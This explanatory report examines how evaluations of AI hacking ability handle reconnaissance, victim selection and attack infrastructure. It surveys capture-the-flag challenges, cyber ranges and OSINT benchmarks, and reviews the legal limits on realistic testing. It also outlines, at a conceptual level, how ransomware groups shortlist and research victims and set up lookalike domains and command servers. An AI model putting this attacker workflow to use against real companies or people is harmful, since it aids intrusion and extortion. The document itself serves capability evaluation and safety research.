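# Reconnaissance, Target Selection and Attack Infrastructure in Evaluations of AI Hacking Ability

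## What happens before a break-in, and how AI hacking tests are built

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test how well AI models can hack. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on text. They can write code and, when connected to the right tools, run commands on a computer and act on the results. A tester gives the model a computer system to attack, or questions about attacking one, and scores its performance. The scores help developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

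Before first gaining access, a real attacker has to pick a victim, learn about it, and set up the domains and servers that the attack will use. These steps are called the pre-compromise phases. In a test, the designer has usually done this work already.

### One company, before anything happens to it

Harrow Pumps is an invented company that makes industrial pumps and employs 300 people. A criminal group that makes its living by locking companies' files and demanding a ransom for the key has not yet heard of Harrow. The group has some money and several thousand potential targets.

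Target selection means deciding which people or organisations to attack. The group wants a company that can pay, loses a lot each day it can't operate, and has defences the group is able to get past. It would rather not attract the attention of the national police. It knows almost nothing about the candidates yet, and finding out takes time, so it goes by rough signs such as size, country and line of business. The group shortlists Harrow and a few dozen other companies.

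The group then begins reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a possible victim. Much of this is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information compiled from publicly available sources. The group learns who at Harrow approves payments, which outside firm looks after the computers, and that Harrow bought a smaller competitor last year. The purchase is of interest because a merger can leave behind machines that nobody keeps track of. The group gradually maps Harrow's attack surface, which is all the systems, accounts and people that an outsider can reach. Most of that surface is useless to an attacker. The hard part is judging which two or three items deserve effort, and which of the collected facts are out of date or belong to another company with a similar name.

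The group also needs attack infrastructure, meaning the domains, servers and accounts an attacker sets up or takes over to run an attack. For Harrow, that might be a web address that employees would mistake for a supplier's, an email account to write from, and a command server, through which the attacker sends instructions to compromised machines. None of it should be traceable to the group, and it has to keep working long enough to be useful.

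Just before the break-in, Harrow is still unharmed, and quite possibly nobody there has noticed anything. The group has decided whom to attack, through which person or machine, under what pretence and from where, but it can still drop Harrow and move to the next name on the list. Real groups don't always follow this order. A group may keep its infrastructure running all year and choose victims to suit it, or it may start from a flaw in a widely used product and then look for companies that use it.

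### Reading and probing, choosing and studying

Reconnaissance is passive if it only reads what is already public, and active if it sends traffic to the victim's systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, makes much the same distinction between active scanning, in which the attacker probes the victim's infrastructure over the network, and other forms of reconnaissance, which involve no direct interaction. Looking Harrow up in a public company register is passive and Harrow cannot detect it, whereas checking which of its machines respond is active and can leave a trace in its logs. The distinction also affects what a researcher may do without Harrow's permission.

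Some cases don't fit these categories well. Browsing Harrow's website sends traffic to it, but the visit looks like a customer's. A criminal who buys stolen data about Harrow never touches its systems, but the data were not public. MITRE also counts messages that trick employees into giving away information as reconnaissance, though these go to people and don't probe any machines.

Attackers gather information both to choose a victim and to study one they have already chosen, but the two tasks call for different judgement. When choosing, they compare many candidates with little evidence about each, and can waste weeks on a company that cannot pay. Studying a chosen company requires more detail, and the attacker may overlook a forgotten server or trust an old staff list.

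This difference affects how tests are built. One carefully made imaginary company is enough to test whether a model can study a victim, but testing whether it can choose one takes many companies, some of them better prospects than others. The tester also needs a defensible ground truth (the known correct answer against which a tester scores the model's output) about which companies are the better prospects. How much an attacker gains from choosing well depends on how many attacks he can run.

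### How defenders describe these phases

Two descriptions of a cyberattack have become standard, and people who evaluate AI models borrow from both. The first comes from the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin, where Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, laid out an "intrusion kill chain" of seven stages. The material is older than the date suggests, since the company's observations in it run from 2004 to 2010. The stages are:

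1. reconnaissance;
2. weaponization, in which the attacker packs malicious code into a deliverable file;
3. delivery of that file to the victim;
4. exploitation, when the code runs;
5. installation of a lasting back door;
6. command and control, when the compromised machine reports to the attacker's server;
7. actions on objectives, for instance stealing data.

The attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack.

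Hutchins and colleagues define reconnaissance as "Research, identification and selection of targets", so picking Harrow out of thousands and reading up on Harrow belong to the same stage. This is a little odd because they adapted their model from American military targeting doctrine, which has a separate first step for finding targets suitable for engagement, before the steps of fixing their location and tracking them.

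The kill chain has no separate stage for infrastructure, which appears only where the attacker uses it, under delivery and under command and control. In March 2009, for example, Lockheed Martin's incident team caught three malicious emails within three weeks. The first went to only five people and contained a copy of a genuine document from an aerospace association's website, so the analysts concluded that the attacker had done reconnaissance there. Their record of the reconnaissance stage consists of the recipient list and the copied document. The third email used a software flaw unknown to both the vendor and the defenders, but it came through the same network address as the second. Overlaps like this let the team connect the attempts and stop the new one. The team's tables list the address under delivery. The attacker must have rented or taken over that address at some point, but the kill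 chain has no place to record when or how.

The second description is ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. It sorts that behaviour into tactics (the attacker's aims) and techniques (ways of achieving them). *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises in which MITRE staff imitated known attackers inside part of MITRE's own network, assuming the break-in had already succeeded. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE did not publish PRE-ATT&CK, a companion covering what attackers do before they have access, until 2017.

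PRE-ATT&CK divided the period before a break-in much more finely than any framework before or since. Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK® Framework Tactics*, an overview by a training company, lists 15 tactics for it. One was Target Selection, described as narrowing down from strategic goals to a specific target. Another covered establishing and maintaining infrastructure, and six covered gathering information about a victim's technology, people and organisation and finding the weaknesses in each.

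MITRE then moved this material into the main catalogue in two steps. In April 2018, it added a tactic called Initial Access to cover the part of PRE-ATT&CK about launching the attack and getting in (MITRE, *Updates*, 2018). The larger step came on 27 October 2020, when version 8 replaced PRE-ATT&CK with two new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development (MITRE, *Updates*, 2020).

CyCognito's *MITRE ATT&CK*, a blog post by a company that scans its customers' attack surfaces, explains why PRE-ATT&CK was condensed into two tactics. It says security practitioners and the MITRE team had observed that organisations knew too little about pre-compromise behaviour, which held them back from putting controls in place against later stages. This explanation is plausible but second-hand, and the post also recommends CyCognito's own product for these tactics. By the post's count, PRE-ATT&CK had 148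 techniques, and the two new tactics started with 16 between them, plus 57 sub-techniques. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* now lists 12 techniques for Reconnaissance and nine for Resource Development.

In MITRE's ATT&CK, Reconnaissance covers actively or passively gathering information about a victim's organisation, infrastructure and staff. Resource Development covers creating, buying or stealing what an attack needs, such as domains, servers, accounts and malicious software. It also includes buying access to a system that someone else has already compromised, which would skip most of the steps in the Harrow story. The buyer chooses a victim from the systems on sale and leaves much of the earlier work to the seller.

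MITRE no longer lists Target Selection as a tactic, and none of its 15 current tactics covers deciding whom to attack. The names of the techniques under Reconnaissance, such as "Gather Victim Identity Information", imply that the attacker already has a victim.

| What the attacker does | Kill chain | PRE-ATT&CK, 2017–2020 | ATT&CK now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses Harrow out of many companies | Part of reconnaissance | Target Selection | No tactic |
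| Reads public information about Harrow | Reconnaissance | Three information-gathering tactics | Reconnaissance |
| Obtains domains and servers | No stage | Establish & Maintain Infrastructure | Resource Development |
| Invents people or firms to pose as | No stage | Persona Development | Resource Development |
| Prepares malicious software | Weaponization | Build Capabilities | Resource Development |

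The most likely reason for the gap is that defenders wrote both descriptions, largely from the traces of attacks. After a break-in, Harrow's investigators can recover the email, the command server's address and perhaps a probe from the week before. But Harrow has no record of the thousands of other companies that the group considered and passed over. Defenders can't do much even about reconnaissance as a whole. Hutchins and colleagues list two countermeasures, web analytics and firewall rules, compared with five against command and control.

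The choice of scheme also affects how people count AI misuse. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) sorted examples of attackers' use of AI by kill-chain stage. They put the generation of fake company profiles under weaponization, alongside work on malware, presumably because it fit no other stage. They put research into publicly reported software flaws under reconnaissance, while MITRE lists acquiring such information under Resource Development. So a claim that attackers use AI mainly for reconnaissance may depend in part on which scheme the author used.

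### What the tester tells the model about its target

Rodriguez and colleagues list the usual forms of AI cyber evaluation, and Harrow can illustrate what each would give the AI at the start.

**Question sets** test what a model knows about a subject, without giving it a target to investigate. A question might describe a company like Harrow in a few lines and ask where it is most exposed, but the question already contains every relevant fact. If a set includes questions about reconnaissance, good answers show that the model knows what kinds of sources exist for what kinds of facts, but not whether it would spot the one useful line in a hundred pages about a real company.

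**Capture-the-flag challenges** are self-contained security puzzles that count as solved when the player finds a hidden string, the flag. They run in isolated environments. A Harrow version would contain the forgotten server but not the rest of the company. The model typically gets a short description, the flag's format, and some files or the machine's address. It may still have to work out what software the machine runs, which is active reconnaissance on a very small scale. But unlike Harrow's attackers, it knows that this machine is the target and can be confident that there is a way in, because somebody built the puzzle to have one.

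The result is usually the number of challenges solved. Rodriguez and colleagues ran an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from the firm Pattern Labs, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so the score is useful mostly as an example.

**Cyber ranges** are simulated networks of several machines, built for practice or testing. A range modelled on Harrow would include the staff login page, office computers, a mail server and a database of pump designs. The tester often gives the model a machine to work from, a goal, and some indication of which network addresses are in the exercise. The model then has to map the network, which takes far more exploration than a single puzzle. If it starts with a foothold inside the network, this mapping is part of what MITRE calls Discovery, a tactic for attackers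 who are already in. It needs reconnaissance in the sense used above only if it starts outside. In both cases, everything the model can reach is part of the exercise, so it never has to work out whether a machine belongs to Harrow or to an unrelated firm.

**Uplift studies** measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help. The organisers brief the participants, who pass on as much as they like to the model, so what the model learns about the target depends on the task. If the task is to break into a practice machine, the study starts at the same point as a capture-the-flag challenge. If it is to write a deceptive email to a Harrow accountant whom the organisers describe in a paragraph, the organisers have already done the reconnaissance. In principle, an uplift study could include all the work that comes before a break-in, because people can search, compare options and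 change their minds over days. However, participants allowed to do this would soon be looking into real companies.

Rodriguez and colleagues also mention forecasting studies, which estimate how AI will change the cost or frequency of attacks. No model carries out an attack in these studies, and they can cover any phase for which someone is willing to give a numerical estimate.

Testers have good reasons for giving models a target. When two models attack the same server, a difference in their scores is evidence about the models. If each had picked its own target, one might have scored higher just by finding an easier company. Testers can also check whether a model succeeded by whether it produces the flag, a hidden string, but they have no equivalent check for whether Harrow was a good choice of target.

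## What existing evaluations cover and leave out

Some researchers who test AI hacking ability criticize existing tests for neglecting parts of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) assembled their own set of tests in response to this problem. In their introduction, they write that exploiting software flaws gets much attention, while reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access to a compromised system) are under-researched. In their conclusion, they describe only evasion and persistence as overlooked, but add that misuse of AI for reconnaissance is important to assess. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary for a wider audience, also lists evasion and persistence as neglected, but not reconnaissance.

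None of these statements is based on a count of existing tests by phase, and none mentions target selection or attack infrastructure. Checking the claim requires looking at what a model has to do in each test, starting with Google DeepMind's own.

### Google DeepMind's 50 challenges

The DeepMind team started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries. In some of these, attackers used AI for work that comes before a break-in, such as researching defence organisations and making sense of a public database of an organisation's staff.

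The team used these records, incident data and expert advice to choose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, inserting commands into a website's database, planting malicious code in web pages, and exploiting flaws that nobody has yet reported. It favoured types that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. It looked for bottlenecks in each type, meaning stages that are especially hard or costly for the attacker. One bottleneck in phishing was gathering information about the target, and one in exploiting unreported flaws was choosing the targets where the flaw would have the most impact. In a survey about past attacks, Google's own security experts also put reconnaissance among the most common bottlenecks.

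The team had identified both reconnaissance and target selection as stages where AI might make a difference, but its tests cover the first only in part and the second not at all. The 50 challenges from Pattern Labs are of three types. In the first, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in something small, such as a single service or machine. In the second, it has to operate without setting off detection software. In the third, it has a broader goal in a simulated network and has to do some exploring. As Rodriguez and colleagues describe them, none of the three types involves searching the live web for real people, comparing possible victims, or obtaining domains and servers. For each challenge, the model received a goal, details of the environment and instructions for the tools, and had 30 commands to produce the flag.

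Rodriguez and colleagues break down Gemini 2.0 Flash's 11 successes by reporting its success rate for four groups of skills:

| Group of challenges | Reported success rate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

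The counts in the last column are reconstructed, because the paper's text gives only percentages. If every challenge belongs to exactly one group, these are the only group sizes that match all four percentages and add up to 50 challenges and 11 successes. Some challenges may belong to two groups, since Rodriguez and colleagues say that each targets "at least one" bottleneck. But the counts fit exactly, and 11.11% most likely means one success in nine.

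The model solved only one of the nine reconnaissance challenges, which is very little evidence about its ability at reconnaissance. If the nine are treated as a random sample of reconnaissance tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 48%, which is too wide to establish that the model was worse at reconnaissance than at operational security. The low score may also partly reflect the small syntax errors that the model often made in its commands. The team suspects that it did better at operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax.

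It is also unclear how much open-source intelligence (OSINT) the nine challenges contained. The group's label includes OSINT, network reconnaissance and deciding which findings matter. But the reconnaissance techniques the paper lists are active scanning, gathering information about the victim's machines, exploring websites, mapping networks and discovering network credentials. None of these involves finding out who works at a company like Harrow Pumps and what they do there. Any OSINT challenge run in an isolated environment presumably meant searching material the designer had planted.

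Flynn and colleagues write that the framework covers every phase of the attack chain, and in a sense it does, since the paper lists at least three techniques under each of Lockheed Martin's seven stages. But no stage is specifically for choosing a victim or obtaining infrastructure, so a test can cover all seven without including either.

### What other tests call reconnaissance

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) appears to contradict the claim that reconnaissance is neglected. It sorts papers on AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, by the stages of an attack that each agent supports. It counts 35 papers on reconnaissance and 22 on scanning. Only finding vulnerabilities (52 papers) and exploiting them (50) have more than reconnaissance. By this count, the neglected stages come after the break-in, with 13 papers on what an attacker does once inside,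 three on smuggling data out and two on persistence.

However, the survey counts what agents can do, whether or not anyone measured it. An agent that scans a machine before exploiting it counts towards reconnaissance even if its developers scored only the exploit. The survey's stages don't include choosing a target or setting up infrastructure, partly because it borrows from a standard for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The client is the target, so the tester doesn't need to choose one.

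*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), an evaluation of AI models at penetration testing, uses "reconnaissance" in a narrow sense. Its examples are scanning machines and listing the services they offer. The paper lists 12 of MITRE's tactics as the basis for its choice of tasks, but leaves out Resource Development, the tactic that covers infrastructure.

Capture-the-flag challenges leave even less room for work on people and organisations. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of beginners, lists the main categories as reverse engineering, web, cryptography, binary exploitation, forensics and miscellaneous. An OSINT puzzle would have to go under miscellaneous. *CRAKEN* (2025), which presents an AI agent for such challenges, matches those in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection, to MITRE's techniques. The most frequent techniques are exploiting flaws in a user's software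 (36 challenges), hijacking the way a program runs (24) and exploiting an application that faces the internet (17). All three require a system to attack, which the challenge supplies.

Combining many tests doesn't fill the gap if they all leave out the same stages. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) has more than 10,000 test items in five categories: individual capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which each side attacks and defends, cyber ranges, knowledge questions and privacy. No category is for researching victims, choosing between them or preparing infrastructure. The privacy category tests whether a model recognises and protects personal information that turns up during security work, not how well it can find such information. The knowledge questions can't replace a practical test either, since models answered about 70% of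 them correctly but succeeded 20% to 40% of the time in the contests, which take many steps against a live opponent.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), a Fudan University team, object in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that tests of attacks on web applications often start from a service already known to be vulnerable, so they reveal little about whether a model can find the weak spot. Their benchmark has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. At the hardest setting, the model gets only the application's address and has to look for hidden pages and inputs. In easier settings, it is also told which pages are vulnerable, and then what type of flaw each one has.

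The best of the six AI systems that Liu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex coding tool, solved 16.1% of the web tasks at first and 33.0% with more concrete hints. Part of that gain may come from knowing the type of flaw, which helps with exploitation as well as the search. But the researchers also report that the systems often missed hidden parts of the attack surface. A test that points to the vulnerable page skips work that is hard for models, so its scores will be higher than they should be.

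AgentCyberRange begins after the target has been chosen. Liu and colleagues divide an attack into reconnaissance, web exploitation, spreading through the internal network and reporting, and they test the middle two because they consider those the most critical. The closest AgentCyberRange comes to testing target selection is in its eight simulated company networks, which have 156 machines in total. Many services have no vulnerability, and some networks contain honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The model has to choose which machines are worth attacking, and some of the AI systems tested did touch the decoys. This is a small version of the problem Harrow's attackers face when they shortlist companies, except that the machines all belong to the same victim.

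Liu and colleagues also discuss *The Last Ones*, a test from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. It measures how far a model gets through a 32-step attack. This provides good evidence of how well a model can sustain a long attack, but it doesn't test target selection, because the designers had to choose the target to define the steps in advance.

The complaint that evaluations neglect the pre-compromise phases is therefore true of only some of those phases. Many published tests have a model scan a machine that the tester supplies. Far fewer have it research people and organisations, and none of these benchmarks includes a task that involves choosing a victim from a population or obtaining domains and servers. Developers also run unpublished tests, some of which may cover more.

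### Separate tests for open-source research

Researchers study how well AI gathers open-source intelligence, but mostly separately from the work on hacking. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. Fourteen of these were on unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing, but the team examined 48 relevant ones in detail. Most were about helping police, intelligence analysts or companies' security staff.

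Palmieri and colleagues found no open benchmark that the field shares. One group designed a formal method for scoring OSINT agents, with its own measures and a private set of tasks, but no later group adopted it. Another compared agents on private tasks, and a third used six measures on a private collection of documents. Each result may be sound, but nobody can compare it with the others or repeat it with a newer model. Palmieri and colleagues compared ten evaluations and rated only two as highly replicable. One of those used general-knowledge questions and the other sorted Twitter posts, so neither had an agent investigate anybody.

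More than 20 studies in the survey raised concerns about hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up or that its sources don't support. Only one measured how often they appear in the finished output of an OSINT system, and it found a rate of 4%. That system ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and used a private library that the researcher had curated for the purpose. It also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4% as the best case. Harrow's attackers would work with abandoned web pages and other people's mistakes, and the rate under those conditions is unknown.

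The form of a test can change the conclusion. On one set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 91.25%, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) instead follows the daily work of cyber threat analysts, who sort incoming reports, research the important ones further and write up the results. Palmieri and colleagues report that its tasks included sorting 488 articles and following up 55 web addresses, and that experts judged the written reports. No model was good enough at describing complex attackers or at writing reports that a security team could act on.

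*CyberThreat-Eval* comes closest of the evaluations here to a realistic test of open-source research, but it tests the research that defenders do. Its analysts read about attackers, often in polished reports by other professionals. Someone investigating Harrow would have to piece together scraps of information that nobody wrote for that purpose. The skills overlap, however. This is a guess, but a model that can't yet write a reliable report on a criminal group may well struggle to research a company too.

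### Why these phases are hard to measure

The law limits what testers can do with real people and companies. Even with full permission from everyone involved, a tester would have trouble scoring reconnaissance, target selection and attack infrastructure.

Exploitation gives immediate feedback because an exploit either triggers the vulnerability or fails, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. *A Survey on Agentic Security* concludes that research clusters in the stages where such feedback is available. A file of notes on Harrow provides none. A tester can ask for one known fact, such as who approves payments, and check whether the right name appears. But a model could pass by listing 40 employees, and a short, well-judged file could fail because it left out that one name. Judging the whole file takes experts, who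 are slow and expensive. Some of the studies with human judgement that Palmieri and colleagues discuss are small. Two had ten participants each, and a third examined three posts.

Many of the facts can't be checked against a settled answer. If Harrow's website still lists a finance manager who left in March, a model that repeats the name has read the source correctly but is wrong. Other sources are false. Palmieri and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.96 million posts from 48 online OSINT communities that found misinformation in 9% of them. A tester can remove the errors from the material beforehand, but then the model no longer has to decide what to believe, and that is a large part of reconnaissance.

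Target selection is harder to evaluate. Whether Harrow was a good choice depends on how an attack on it would have gone compared with attacks on the companies passed over, and nobody can run that experiment. A list of real victims is a poor substitute because it shows whom attackers chose rather than the best targets, and it omits victims who kept quiet. Infrastructure is between the two in difficulty. A tester can quickly see whether a server works, but may need weeks and a capable opponent to learn whether it would have stayed hidden.

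Tests on the live web are harder to repeat than tests on simulated networks. AgentCyberRange's software resets every target between runs so that each model meets the same one, but evaluators can't reset the web. If Harrow's accountant changes jobs on Wednesday, a model tested on Thursday faces a different task from one tested on Monday, and a gap between their scores may be due to that change rather than to the models. Evaluators can keep the material constant by saving a copy of the relevant pages, but they do part of the search themselves when they choose which pages to save.

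A model's training data may also contain the answers to a test. Google DeepMind used unpublished challenges to prevent this, but a tester can't do the same with public information about a real person. If a model correctly names a large company's finance director, it may have found the name through research or recalled it from training. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it matters to the tester because recall won't help with an accountant at a 300-person pump maker who barely appears in the training data. Repeating the test without web access gives some idea of how much the model recalled. Using invented people and companies avoids the problem but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

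Finally, reconnaissance looks much the same whether or not the person doing it is hostile. Recruiters, journalists and salespeople all want to know who does what at Harrow. Palmieri and colleagues similarly point out that attackers and honest investigators use the same public databases of internet-connected machines. Although a working exploit is fairly good evidence of a dangerous ability, a good company profile is evidence of a useful research assistant, and a high score for that doesn't much help a developer decide whether to release a model. If the tester makes the hostile purpose explicit, the model may refuse, and the score then measures its willingness to help more than its skill.

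### If reconnaissance is easy for AI

There is also a case against testing reconnaissance. Zhuo and colleagues call exploit chaining, in which an attacker combines several flaws to get further than any one of them would allow, "a much more difficult task than reconnaissance". If current models already do reconnaissance well, nearly all of them will pass a test of it, and testers won't be able to use the scores to tell models apart or spot new dangers. A tester with a limited budget would do better to spend it on exploit chaining. Zhuo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They want benchmarks for the whole course of an attack, and complain that existing ones omit both exploit chaining and command and control.

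They offer little evidence for the ranking. Their table of the best results on existing benchmarks has no category for reconnaissance or exploit chaining. Their example of reconnaissance is writing and sending phishing emails, which would fall under delivery in the kill chain. MITRE would count it as reconnaissance only if the email was meant to extract information. Writing a plausible email to Harrow's accountant is probably easy for any recent model, but that is a different task from finding out which supplier she is expecting an invoice from.

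Still, they may be right about much of reconnaissance. Reading public pages and picking out names and roles is close to what people use language models for every day. The weak results from Google DeepMind's challenges come from an old model, so they are little evidence of what current models can do.

But being good at researching one company isn't the same as being good at sorting through thousands. Suppose a criminal group screens 10,000 companies, of which 200 are worth attacking, and its model judges each company correctly 95% of the time. It will find 190 of the 200, but it will also wrongly pick 490 of the other 9,800, so only 28% of its shortlist is any good. At 99% accuracy, the shortlist has 198 good prospects and 98 bad ones, and the share rises to 67%. The two models would look almost identical in a test on a single company. (These numbers are invented, and real errors wouldn't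 be spread so evenly.)

Zhuo and colleagues answer this too, by assuming an attacker who wants the largest total profit from a great many victims and can tolerate failures and hallucinations because each attempt costs so little. Whether that is right depends on how far a wrong choice sets the attacker back. 490 bad prospects are a nuisance if the next step is an automated email, but they could use up the group's whole year if it is a day of skilled work or an attempt that might alert the police.

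The cost of screening also matters. Going through the whole list costs the group $1,000 at ten cents a company and $100,000 at $10 a company. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring something close to this: how well a model can repeat a task across many targets, and how long each task takes. Their published results are success rates on one target at a time.

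## Legal and ethical limits on realistic tests

The most direct way to test whether a model can pick a victim out of thousands, study it and prepare an attack would be to let it work on real companies. Like an attacker, it would profile a real person, scan a real organisation's systems, register a domain that resembles a real brand, run a command server and send someone a deceptive message. Some of these acts are everyday work for recruiters or security firms, but others are illegal unless the right person has agreed first, and who that is depends on the act.

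### Compiling a profile of a real person

Suppose Harrow were a real company and a tester asked a model to find out which accountant approves its payments and what an attacker could learn about her. In the United States, the first law to check is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information, as the law firm Gibson Dunn quotes it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It allows prosecutions and civil suits. Many websites ban automated collection in their terms of use. If breaking those terms made access unauthorised, using a program to copy the accountant's public profile from such a site would be a federal crime.

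The Supreme Court rejected a reading of that kind in *Van Buren*. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes the case as the Court's first serious look at the law. Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that an improper purpose doesn't make access to permitted information a crime under the CFAA. The majority opinion, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, calls the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot access a system, or a given part of it. The Court did not settle what counts as a gate. A password plainly does, but a sentence in the terms of use may not. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes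 that the Court also left open how a wrongdoer must get around a gate.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to public web pages in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). hiQ, an analytics company, kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court found a serious question as to whether access to a site open to everyone can be "without authorization", even when the site has turned that visitor away. It was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that hiQ could continue copying while the case went on. Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed* adds that the CFAA may still apply to pages behind a login and that website owners can sue on other grounds. LinkedIn did, and in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A month later,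 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. A tester who copies public pages against a site's terms is therefore unlikely to be committing a federal crime but could lose a civil case.

In the European Union, it matters much less that the accountant's details are public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about any identifiable living person, published or not. The UK kept a close copy of the law after leaving the EU. The tester needs a legal ground for compiling the profile, such as the accountant's consent. Without consent, the most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the value of the research against her interests. The tester also normally has to tell her about the profile within a month. Information about health, religion and political opinions gets stricter protection,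 unless she has clearly made it public herself. A model looking for ways to manipulate someone could easily collect these sensitive details without being told to.

The GDPR has exemptions for scientific research, and the term is defined broadly enough in its preamble to include privately funded work. Researchers may reuse data that others collected for a different purpose. They can skip notifying people if doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. They must collect no more data than they need and, where possible, replace names with codes. They also still need a legal ground for using the data. If a tester has profiled one accountant and the profile includes her email address, it would be hard to claim that notifying her takes disproportionate effort. The tester would have to argue that telling her would spoil the experiment, and might still have to tell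 her afterwards.

Consent simplifies most of these legal and ethical problems. But a profile of one consenting person soon includes colleagues, friends and relatives who never agreed, so the tester has to prevent the model from collecting information about them or delete it afterwards.

### Scanning a real organisation's systems

There is a good argument that an ordinary scan bypasses no access restriction under the CFAA, because the machines respond the same way to anyone who scans them. Scott Moulton, a consultant who maintained a county's emergency-call system, scanned connected machines while checking the system's security. One was a web server belonging to VC3, another of the county's contractors. Police had already arrested Moulton when a federal court in Georgia held in 2000 that the scan had done no damage of the kind the CFAA covers.

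Since 19 May 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must also work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer (Legal News). Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) notes that prosecutors will also decline most cases that rest only on breaking a contract's limits on access.

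It isn't clear that an AI evaluation meets this definition. A tester who scans Harrow to measure a model wants to learn about the model, and Harrow's security may be no better afterwards. The tester could strengthen the claim to good faith by reporting every flaw to Harrow, but only if reporting were a real part of the project. According to legal experts cited in *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (Krebs On Security, 2022), even researchers who meet the definition can't use the policy as a defence in court, and it doesn't protect them from civil suits. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can change it without Congress. The department's announcement is now on an archive site with a general warning that the information may be outdated.

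In the UK, researchers have less protection. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised, with no exception for good motives. Ministers accept that this is a problem. In February 2026, a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee that the government was developing "a limited defence" to section 1 (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*). In May, the government said it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill. Late in the year, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* still described that bill as future legislation.

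*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, reports that the proposed defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, according to people briefed on the plans. Researchers would have to stop when they found a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people or 0.4% of the sector's workforce. They would also have to run the tests personally, and the proposals don't address whether a scan by an AI agent would count. An accredited researcher who watches a model scan Harrow might therefore get no protection from the new defence.

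Portugal has gone further. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) describes a 2025 decree that protects good-faith security work even without the owner's permission. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them at once. They must not install malware or overload systems, and they must delete any data within ten days of the problem being fixed. These conditions suit people looking for flaws better than they suit evaluators, who would usually want to keep the data at least long enough to check the model's score.

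Researchers who scan the whole internet have developed their own norms. In 2013, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan published a widely followed list of practices. The list advises researchers to tell their own network's administrators, limit the number and size of scans to what the research needs, spread the traffic out, explain publicly who they are and why they are scanning, and let people opt out. The Michigan team had run about 200 such scans, and fewer than 150 people wrote to them about the scans. These practices reduce harm and complaints but don't amount to authorisation. They also make a test less realistic, because attackers hide who they are.

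### Registering a domain that resembles a real brand

To pose as one of Harrow's suppliers, the model might need a domain that looks like the supplier's. Registering a domain is lawful in itself, and the main risk comes from trademark law. In the United States, a brand owner can sue someone who registers a confusingly similar domain with a bad-faith intent to profit from the brand, and a court can award between $1,000 and $100,000 per domain. A researcher who earns nothing from the domain can reasonably argue that they had no intent to profit.

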